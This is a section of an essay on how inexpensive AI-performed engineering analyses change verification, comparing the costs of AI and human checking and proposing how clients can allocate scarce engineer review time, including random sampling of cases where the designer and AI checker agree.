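### What cheap AI labour changes

Inspectors sample because checking is expensive. *Statistics applied to safeguards* says it might be desirable to verify everything if measurements were not so costly, slow and disruptive. Simulations come close to meeting that condition. Wilke's agents analysed a bracket for about a dollar, so a second AI system could build its own models of 200 similar parts for about $200. Even at $19 each, which is what the whole stent redesign cost in AI model fees, the total would be $3,800. An engineer who charges $800 a day and takes three days per model would charge $480,000 for the same work.

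These figures don't cover every case. The fuller stent model took 17 to 39 hours of computing per run, so 200 analyses of that size would take several thousand hours. But for ordinary parts, the client no longer has to choose which analyses get a second model.

The client instead has to ration engineers' attention. If the designer and the AI checker each make an independent error in 13% of analyses, they will disagree on about 45 of the 200. At half a day each, settling those disagreements takes an engineer about 23 days, far fewer than 600. But when both systems make the same mistake, the analysis never reaches the engineer, so part of the budget has to go to a random sample of the analyses on which they agree.

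Cheap labour also helps the designer, because human checks then cover a smaller share of its work. If a system supplies 2,000 analyses instead of 200, 20 human checks cover 1% of them instead of 10%. The client can limit this effect by requiring similar parts to share one approved set-up.

Human inspection time is scarce even in the nuclear industry, where the stakes are high. The 2025 inspection procedure allowed about 420 hours per site every four years. The smaller inspection that replaced it in July 2026 allows 175 to 210 hours every three years, which is enough for four to seven complex items at the NRC's estimate of 30 to 45 hours each.

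Engineers should therefore spend their hours checking the set-up of each analysis rather than building new models. An engineer who takes an hour per analysis to work out the supports and loads from the drawings and requirements can cover 200 analyses in 25 working days. The same engineer could build only about eight new models in that time.
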